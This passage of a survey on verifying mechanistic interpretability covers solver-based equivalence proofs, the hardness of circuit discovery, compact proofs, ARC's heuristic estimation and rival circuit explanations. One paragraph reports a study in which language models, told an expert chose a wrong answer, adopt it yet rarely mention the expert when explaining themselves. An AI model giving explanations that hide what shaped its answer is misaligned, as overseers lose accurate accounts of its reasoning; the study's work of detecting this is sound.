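Measuring congruity doesn't require describing the algorithm, but it does require finding out which components matter. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because it is enough to identify some components that the task doesn't need, and fast methods exist for estimating which those are. Those methods usually test components one at a time, so they can miss backup heads. In the language model experiment, the component lists came from published circuits that people had already spent a lot of time interpreting, so the experiment doesn't show how well the procedure works on a task that nobody has studied.

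Using a linear comparison also affects which networks match. The disc in modular addition is a linear projection of the torus, but no linear map can recover the torus from the disc. At the first layer, a linear comparison would therefore distinguish a network with a disc from one with a torus, even though both narrow down the answer by frequency. It would also find a close match between the clock and pizza networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, despite the difference in their gradients. Sun and Toneva note that transforming the activations before comparing them could capture non-linear structure. But a sufficiently flexible transformation could make almost any two networks match, the same problem that arises with alignment maps.

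The score probably depends most on how the variants are made. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the interventions determine the level at which the procedure compares interpretations. Ablating unused heads produces only variants that are close to one trained network. It would never turn a network with constant attention into one with ordinary attention, even if both implement the same abstract algorithm. A low score may therefore only mean that the variants covered too few of the possible implementations.

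Ten variants per model is also very few. Sun and Toneva give a formula for how many are needed to estimate an interpretation's compression. By that formula, if 100 small regions cover all the implementations and a random variant is equally likely to land in each, about 760 variants are enough to be 95% sure of a good estimate. The hand-built algorithms had 100 variants each, which were trained to be diverse. For an ordinary language model, nobody has a comparable way to sample networks that run the same algorithm with different weights.

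## Proving a match over all inputs

Two parts can agree on a million test inputs and differ on the next one. A proof rules this out for every input in a stated range. For bilinear layers, comparing the weight tensors gives such a guarantee. We can't multiply out a ReLU network into a tensor like this, so researchers have to search for inputs on which the two parts differ, and so far this works only for small networks.

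### Asking a solver for a counterexample

To prove that two networks f and g match, researchers give both the same input and subtract their outputs. They then ask a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, whether any input in the range X makes the difference larger than a tolerance ε:

$$\exists x \in X:\ |f(x) - g(x)| > \varepsilon$$

If the solver finds such an input, the networks don't match. If it proves there is none, they match to within ε on all of X.

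We can compare the split network, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with a slightly damaged copy, g(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.9·ReLU(−x), on inputs between −1 and 1. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so we can treat each side separately. For positive x, both networks output x. For negative x, f outputs −x and g outputs −0.9x, so they differ by at most 0.1. If ε is 0.2, there is no counterexample and the proof is complete. If ε is 0.05, the solver can return x = −1 as a counterexample, since f outputs 1 there and g outputs 0.9.

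A proof of this kind establishes functional equivalence, but it doesn't show whether the two parts use the same steps. The split and one-neuron networks could be proved equivalent with ε = 0, although they respond differently to ablation.

Each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers rule out most of these without examining them one by one, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding a counterexample to the equivalence of two ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Proving that no counterexample exists is therefore coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) shows that proving two classifiers always choose the same class is also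 coNP-complete.

### Tracking the difference instead of the outputs

Most solvers save time by calculating bounds. In the example, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so f is between 0 and 2, and g is between 0 and 1.9. From these bounds alone, the difference could be from −1.9 to 2, although it is never more than 0.1. Bounding the networks separately doesn't account for their shared input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the problem with two copies of one network, where the errors in separate bounds accumulate even though the true difference is zero.

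Differential verification instead bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer. The neurons in f and g have the same incoming weights, so their activations don't differ. Only the last weight differs, by 0.1. It multiplies an activation between 0 and 1, so the method gives the exact bound of 0.1.

Teuber and colleagues built a tool that does this and tested it on networks before and after pruning. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it proved 150 matches, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On classifiers of handwritten digits, it proved 352 matches and α,β-CROWN proved 175. But α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples among the digit classifiers, 110 compared with the tool's 62, probably because it attacks the networks to find them.

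The method works best when the two networks have similar weights, as they do after pruning. It would probably help much less with separately trained networks, or with a transcoder and the block it imitates, because their neurons don't correspond one to one.

Two classifiers can give nearly equal scores and still choose different classes. For example, one might give two classes scores of 1.00 and 1.01, while the other gives them 1.01 and 1.00. Tracking the difference between the networks' outputs didn't help Teuber and colleagues prove that classifiers always agree, since an input can always lie close to the border between two classes. They therefore propose requiring agreement only where the original network is confident. If it gives a class a probability of at least 0.9, that class's logit exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so a change of 0.1 in that lead can't alter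 the answer.

With this weaker requirement, their tool proved 77 matches for networks that classify particle jets at the Large Hadron Collider, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. But some of these guarantees cover very little, because for three networks both tools could prove agreement only where the original network was at least 99.99999% confident.

The standard collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden neurons each, while a single MLP block in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240. A wide range of inputs also makes verification harder, because it leaves more neurons that could be either on or off. A solver may handle small changes to one image but fail on the same network when the range covers all images.

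Equivalence checks work on large models when both sides are supposed to run the same formula with the same weights. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of one model in different software frameworks, and related tools apply rewriting rules to turn one program's sequence of operations into the other's. These checks can catch programming errors, but they don't help compare two parts with different learned weights.

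### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a solver to find circuits as well as check them. They connect the same input to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at a constant value. The solver then tries to prove that the two sets of logits stay within a tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around each test image. The search starts with the whole network and removes a part only if the proof still succeeds without it.

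On four image datasets, they compared this with the usual method, which checks only sampled inputs. The table shows the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Dataset | Sampled: robust | Sampled: size | Proved: robust | Proved: size | Time per proved circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 100% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
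| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 100% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 100% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 100% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sizes are in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the others. The sampling method took less than half a second per circuit. Its circuits failed surprisingly often given how small the regions were, but adding one to three parts usually fixed them.

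Hadad and colleagues also addressed the arbitrary choice of ablation. They required the circuit to work for every set of values that the activations outside it take across a region of inputs, instead of replacing those activations with zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zeros or averages met this requirement, depending on the dataset. All circuits found with the solver did, and they were similar in size.

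Testing the removal of one part at a time isn't enough to guarantee that a circuit is minimal. Suppose a network has six parts that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0, and its output is the XOR of all six, which equals x₂. The circuit made of the first three parts is correct, and removing any one of them makes it incorrect. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with one part.

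Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. That condition holds if the search requires both of their guarantees, the region used for ablation includes the region of inputs, and any mixture of possible activations also counts as possible. The search then ends with a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit.

A smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the network. Finding small sets of parts whose removal breaks the whole network gives a lower limit on circuit size, because every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each set. For example, if removing part A breaks the network, and removing B and C together also breaks it, then every faithful circuit has at least two parts. In some runs, the circuit already found was exactly as small as this limit allowed.

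### How hard it is to find circuits

These searches are slow partly because the underlying problems are hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to answer various questions about circuits in ordinary multi-layer networks. They found that many of the questions researchers care about are intractable in the worst case.

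Finding a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that reproduces a network's output on one input is NP-complete. Finding one that does so on all inputs is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. We can check a candidate circuit on one input by running it, but just checking it on all inputs is as hard as the equivalence problem above.

The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also NP-complete, even for one input.

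Some easier problems can be solved quickly, such as finding a circuit that works on a given input and one neuron that the circuit needs. If we remove neurons one at a time, in any order, the network works at the start and fails once all are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit, and the next one removed is the neuron it needs. With 1,024 neurons, binary search finds such a point in ten tests. But the circuit may contain hundreds of other neurons that it doesn't need.

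We can also check whether ablating any combination of neurons in a small, fixed group changes the output. Ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets, so we can try them all.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods for finding circuits solve the easier problem. These methods try removing parts one at a time and leave a part out if that does little harm. This may explain why the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

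The worst-case hardness proofs use networks constructed to encode difficult logic problems, so they don't establish how hard the problem is for networks that people actually train. Solvers for such logic problems often do well on practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate the one-input questions into a form that these solvers accept. They acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the problem easier, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence is indirect, since existing methods could fail on a problem that a better method would solve easily. Their results also don't settle whether allowing some error in the network's output would make the search easier.

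### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A general-purpose solver has no information about what a network's weights are for. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an explanation of the network to reduce the amount of checking. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof that the network performs well.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP block. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the other numbers, by 3.44. For the input 20, 23, 21, 5, about 90% of the attention therefore goes to 23.

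There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The brute-force proof runs the model on all of them and gives its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. It needs no explanation of how the model works, but it quickly becomes impossible as the inputs get longer.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, a mixture of other numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them, so we only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers barely affects these models, so the proof assumes the worst order for each combination. This guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times less computation.

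Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
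| Small numbers treated together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with the attention scores bounded more cheaply | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

The guarantees are lower limits. With a guarantee of 70.2%, the model may still succeed on the other 29.8% of inputs, which this proof doesn't cover.

Gross and colleagues interpret the trade-off as a measure of understanding. A shorter proof has to replace checking with knowledge of the mechanism, and the guarantee is weaker if that knowledge is inaccurate. Some of their proofs approximate the table of attention scores by a single pattern. These proofs gave better guarantees for models whose tables were closer to such a pattern. This result is encouraging, but the task is very simple and the models have no MLP blocks or normalisation.

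### Why small errors accumulate

No explanation matches a trained network exactly. When researchers ablate the part left unexplained, they usually replace its values with zeros or averages, but in a proof they have to assume the most harmful values it could take.

Suppose 100 parts each add an unexplained error of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually within about 0.1 of zero. If nothing is known about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total as large as 1 in either direction. Later layers can amplify the error, so this allowance may grow at every layer even if the real error stays small.

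Gross and colleagues found that a simple approximation of the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices, had a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

Knowing how the errors relate can give a tighter worst-case bound. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. If we find the worst case for each part separately, we assume that y is 0 for the first and 10 for the second, and get a total of −10. Grouping the terms that depend on y before taking the worst case gives the correct total of 0. A similar method raised one of Gross and colleagues' guarantees from 34.9% to 70.2%.

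But they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability wouldn't be enough to produce short proofs for large models.

### A dispute about group operations

Proofs have helped to compare rival descriptions of the same network. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements of five objects and predict the result of carrying out both. The 120 possible rearrangements form a group called S₅. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo.

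Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, uses its neurons to multiply the two matrices, and converts the product back into an answer. They describe the use of rotations in modular addition as a special case of this method. Stander and colleagues recreated the experiment for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. For example, a neuron might help determine whether the combined rearrangement moves object 2 to position 4, as 24 of the 120 do.

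Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions are true of individual neurons. Neither description explains how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues don't explain how ReLU neurons multiply the matrices, and Stander and colleagues' description fits many possible choices of weights.

In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' account, the network gives each of the five positions a number, a₁ to a₅. Suppose we carry out rearrangement y and then x. For each object i and final position j, a neuron takes the number of the position that x moves to j and subtracts the number of the position where y puts object i. If object i ends up at j, these positions are the same and the neuron outputs 0. If the neuron fires, object i must end up somewhere else, so the network lowers the logits of all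 answers that put it at j.

Apart from a constant, the logit of a possible answer z is then

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\big(a_{x^{-1}(z(i))} - a_{y(i)}\big)$$

Here y(i) is the position where y puts object i, and x⁻¹ undoes x. For the right answer, all five differences are 0, so the sum is 0. For a wrong answer, the differences still add up to 0, but if the five numbers are different, the differences aren't all 0. At least one must then be positive, so the wrong answer gets a lower logit.

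This requires 25 neurons, one for each pair of object and position. Another set of matrices of the same dimension needs at least 100, which explains why networks learn that set less often than this one. Chughtai and colleagues had observed this difference but not explained it.

To test the descriptions, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of accuracy. They used each description to build an idealised network that follows it exactly, then calculated how far the right answer leads in that network and how much of the lead the differences from the real network could remove. If the lead is 10 and the differences could remove at most 6, the real network must be right, but if they could remove 12, the proof guarantees nothing for that input. The new description treats all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements alike, so a single run of the idealised network gives the lead for all of them.

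For 100 networks trained on S₅, the proofs based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% on the accuracy of every network. The proofs based on the new description gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that brute force takes. Their average bound was only 50.4%, because the bound was near 0% for roughly half of the networks.

Wu and colleagues say they discovered two gaps in their understanding by trying to prove the bounds and failing. In some networks, the neurons didn't share the same numbers for the positions, and in others some required neurons were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

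Stander and colleagues supported their account with a series of interventions, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction from a network for which that account can't be right. A strong guarantee is therefore better evidence for a description than these interventions are.

A guarantee of 0% accuracy is much weaker evidence against a description. The coset description does capture something real about the neurons, and a cleverer proof might use it to guarantee a higher accuracy. The result also depends on how someone chooses to turn the informal description into a proof. Because the proof is about accuracy, it supports the description only to the extent that the description reduces the checking required.

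Wu and colleagues mention similar work on modular addition, in which Chun Hei Yip and colleagues treated the sum over neurons as an approximate integral to bound the error. In all of these proofs, people, not AI, worked out the strategy and proved that it gives valid bounds. An ordinary program then calculated the bounds for each trained network.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to keep the link between explanation and prediction without assuming the worst case. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of estimating how often 0 appears among the decimal digits of π. If we treat the digits as random, the best guess is one in ten. This guess isn't a proof, and we would revise it if someone pointed out a pattern in the digits.

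A heuristic explanation of a neural network works in the same way. We would estimate that the 100 errors of 0.01 or −0.01 add up to about 0, unless we had found a reason for their signs to agree. Unlike a valid proof, this estimate can be wrong if we overlook such a reason, but unexplained noise no longer ruins the result.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input, and tests its estimates against sampling. Suppose x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) then each average 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so the split network's average output is their sum, about 0.80. In a deeper network, each neuron receives a sum of many activations, which is approximately normal if the layers are wide and the weights are random. The method passes this approximate distribution from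 layer to layer and tracks the most important deviations from it.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had lower error than sampling across a very wide range of computing budgets. In some cases, they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, though, because ARC hadn't optimised the code.

The advantage was even greater for rare outputs. A thousand samples will usually miss an event that happens once in 100,000 inputs. The method sometimes estimated probabilities this small to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as sampling. ARC also used it to estimate how much the outputs of two networks with different widths differ, and trained one network to imitate the other by reducing that estimate. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

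All of these networks had random weights. Training can create the kind of structure that the method ignores, and ARC says that extending the method to trained networks will be much harder. In *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, the largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to fully understand it.

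The October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* describes tests on larger trained models, transformers with one to four layers. In these tests, methods that use the model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. These methods estimate one probability at a time and don't explain the whole model.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach fails.

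## Ruling out rival explanations

The proofs about group operations favoured one description of the networks partly because there was a second to compare it with. Researchers usually propose and test a single explanation, so they don't find out how many others would have passed the same tests.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted rival explanations by training networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Each network took two inputs, each 0 or 1 plus a little random noise, and learned a logic gate such as XOR. The network in the main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

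Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies. The circuit-first strategy is to find a part of the network that can do the task alone, then work out what its neurons mean. They tried every circuit, kept those that gave the right answer on all the test data, and tried to label each neuron with a logic gate. They accepted a label if, given the labels of the neurons in the previous layer, the activations that stood for 1 didn't overlap with those that stood for 0.

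The algorithm-first strategy starts with formulas for the computation, such as (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B) for XOR, which means "A or B, but not both". For each formula, it then searches for neurons that could hold the intermediate values, such as A ∨ B, and keeps the assignments that pass every interchange intervention.

In the XOR network, 85 circuits gave perfect answers. They had an average of about 536 possible sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first strategy found another 159 explanations using only two formulas.

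When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the search skipped circuits that contained more than 70% of the network. No network had just one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had just one algorithm-first explanation.

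Training a network on more gates at once, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, with no further significant change beyond that. A network trained on more gates presumably has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do a huge number of tasks, but they are also far wider than these networks.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They applied the circuit search to its last few layers, which were as small as the toy networks, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the unchanged earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole classifier, so the whole classifier has at least 3,209 circuits.

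### How much the explanations differ

These counts are so large partly because the tests are weak. The circuit search checks only the final answer, not whether the circuit is complete or minimal, and XOR has only four inputs apart from the noise. Sun and Toneva point out that if circuits needn't be minimal, anyone can make a new one by adding a variable that doesn't affect the output.

Some of the explanations differ only in how they label the neurons' values. In another XOR network, 4 of 56 formulas passed. One was (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B), and another was ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)), or "not both and not neither". The two formulas used the same pair of neurons but swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 in each neuron. They predict the same result for any change to those neurons, so neither is a better explanation than the other.

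Other differences between explanations matter more. In the same network, the value A ∨ B could be in either of two neurons. An explanation that puts it in one neuron leaves out the other, which suggests that changing the other neuron should have no effect. Interchange interventions on the chosen neurons don't test this prediction. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a part out, which would probably eliminate many of these rival explanations.

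Theory also gives a reason to expect rival circuits in large networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits that share few connections can all be faithful to the same behaviour. A network with 30 connections has over a billion possible circuits, so some very different ones will have nearly the same output. If the model scores the right answer well above the others, the small difference in output doesn't change its prediction.

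### Different circuits, same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, examines whether a language model uses different mechanisms when researchers find different circuits on different inputs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used copying as their main task. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens, and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. All the tokens in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer words to very common ones, or from a control mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. They used ACDC, a method that removes connections that barely affect the output.

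The circuits differed mostly because repeating the extraction changed the result. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band.

They then started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random connections instead raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the improvement on other conditions was 81 to 97% of the improvement on the original band. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band.

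A negative result like this could mean that the tests can't detect specialised mechanisms. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and looking up the answer in a memorised table, with the first token of the prompt showing which to use. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads in the later layers and table lookup relied on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of one rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The main result is much more convincing because the tests did detect specialised mechanisms in these models.

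The number of mechanisms therefore depends on how finely they are described. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, which suggests several mechanisms. But all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads were in the shared part of the circuits, so there seems to be one mechanism if it is described only as "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next".

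This only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. It shows that two different sets of connections aren't evidence of two mechanisms, so counting circuits exaggerates the number of real rivals. But many of the explanations found for the toy networks were different descriptions of a single circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't compare descriptions. They also don't know whether the models have several independent routes to the answer or one route that ACDC can prune in different ways. They take their result as evidence that circuits aren't unique in larger models either.

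### A case where the circuits disagree

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) challenges the idea that different circuits for a task are interchangeable. Mahale looked for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits were mostly in the early layers and 44% mostly in the late ones.

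To see whether the circuits behaved alike, Mahale compared which prompts they got right, using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two circuits are each right on a random 90% of prompts, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, and their kappa is 0. The circuits' kappa was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another got right.

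This contradicts Bayat Makou and colleagues less than it seems to. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%. Guessing between two names would give about the same accuracy, so circuits at that level can't be expected to agree. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits each recovered at least 80% of the original accuracy in all but the smallest model. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's larger circuits, whose accuracy reached 95%. Those circuits agree on most prompts but fail on different ones, so they aren't interchangeable for explaining the failures.

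### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from that study. As we saw, sparse autoencoders and flexible alignment maps can appear to explain random networks. Méloux and colleagues show how to test probes for the same problem. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. The probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

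For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the start), and it survives random layers. A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the effect was real, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated it.

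The test itself is simple. If B random networks go through the same analysis as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer (such as how a given ablation changes the output), which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest average error. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

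More data from the same tests reduces the error in an estimate, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same result on every one of those tests. To choose between them, the researcher has to allow fewer explanations or run different tests, usually by trying new interventions.

### Choosing a control

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether a method responds to something the network learned, but it doesn't rule out a different learned mechanism. Randomising only one block, or using a partly trained checkpoint, gives a more specific comparison.

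Comparing the chosen parts with a random set of the same size shows whether they matter more than other parts. Mahale's circuits pass a version of this test. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs led to different descriptions of the mechanism's location and size, compared with 42% for random circuits.

But general-purpose parts can also pass this test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating circuits made of whole components did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size, but circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their task, but varied more from one example to the next.

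*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that the random control can be misleading. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the neurons produced nearly the same signal for every question. The model depended on that signal, but there was no evidence that it contained information about any particular capital.

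Directions in activation space need a similar control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told language models that an expert had chosen a certain wrong answer. This made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they hardly ever mentioned the expert when they explained their answers afterwards. To find out whether information about the expert's choice still influenced the explanation, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that predicted the expert's choice.

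In one model, intervening on this direction changed the next-token predictions in the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry did. But directions fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of it didn't depend on which answer the expert had chosen. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these experiments haven't established a causal influence, but doesn't rule one out, because the information might take an untested route.

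These controls test whether a result could arise without the claimed mechanism, but they don't compare the mechanism with a specific alternative. That comparison requires specifying a rival mechanism that gives the same outputs and finding an intervention that should have different effects under the two mechanisms.

### An intervention on which rivals disagree

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a small network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. The candidate circuits are {A}, {B} and {A, B}, and we set any part outside the circuit being tested to 0.

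All three circuits give the right output for both inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, because {A} and {B} are the same size and play identical roles. But we can set one part to 1 when the input is 0:

| Input | Intervention | Network | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
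| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third row rules out {B}, because changing A would have no effect if the circuit didn't include A. The fourth row rules out {A} in the same way. If X is 0 on 70% of inputs, {B} gives the wrong prediction on 70% of the runs in which we set A to 1. More runs without an intervention would not have revealed these errors.

These interventions put the network in a state that no input produces. We can't avoid that here, because the circuits give the same results on every ordinary run.

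In a language model, nobody knows in advance which parts duplicate each other, so Yavuz tried every subset of a small group of neurons. The questions had an intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a question about the first step, which usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then copied each of the 4,096 possible subsets of those neurons.

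The model often preferred the wrong answer after only a few neurons had changed. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each worked on their own. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions where copying all 12 neurons worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Someone who had tested only one subset might have concluded that it was the mechanism. But this kind of search is practical only for small groups of neurons.

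### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers can check their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr compiles such networks, but their weights look unlike those of a trained network. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow programs compiled by Tracr. The training also penalizes any effect that parts outside the planted circuit have on the output, which should remove many rival circuits.

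On the *InterpBench* models, ACDC recovered the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, an older method, and about as well as a leading gradient method. But each of these models runs only one algorithm, while a language model runs many at once. Success on *InterpBench* therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a language model, though failure suggests it probably won't.

A method can also find the right parts but describe them incorrectly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks of this kind test only whether a method locates the circuit. It extends *InterpBench* with a test of whether AI agents can explain what each part does.

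### Whether there has to be only one explanation

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each is useful for predicting or controlling the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system with different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

This view is clearly right about the two XOR formulas that differ only in their labels. More generally, if two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention on every part, they describe corresponding steps, and it is hard to see what other difference between them could matter.

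In practice, researchers can only show that explanations agree about the interventions they have tested. The circuits {A} and {B} agree about every input, so either is enough to predict the output. But someone who knew only about {A} and ablated A to remove the behaviour would find that nothing changed. The same could happen with two groups of neurons that each change an answer on their own.

Simplicity can help researchers choose among the remaining explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single one out in their networks. Trying more interventions is safer. If at least one explanation correctly predicts the result of every intervention, new interventions can rule out others but not that one. Researchers can then report the remaining explanations and the interventions they tried. If one of these explanations places a behaviour in the early layers and another places it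 in the late layers, an ablation could probably rule out at least one of them.

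## Deciding how much verification a use requires

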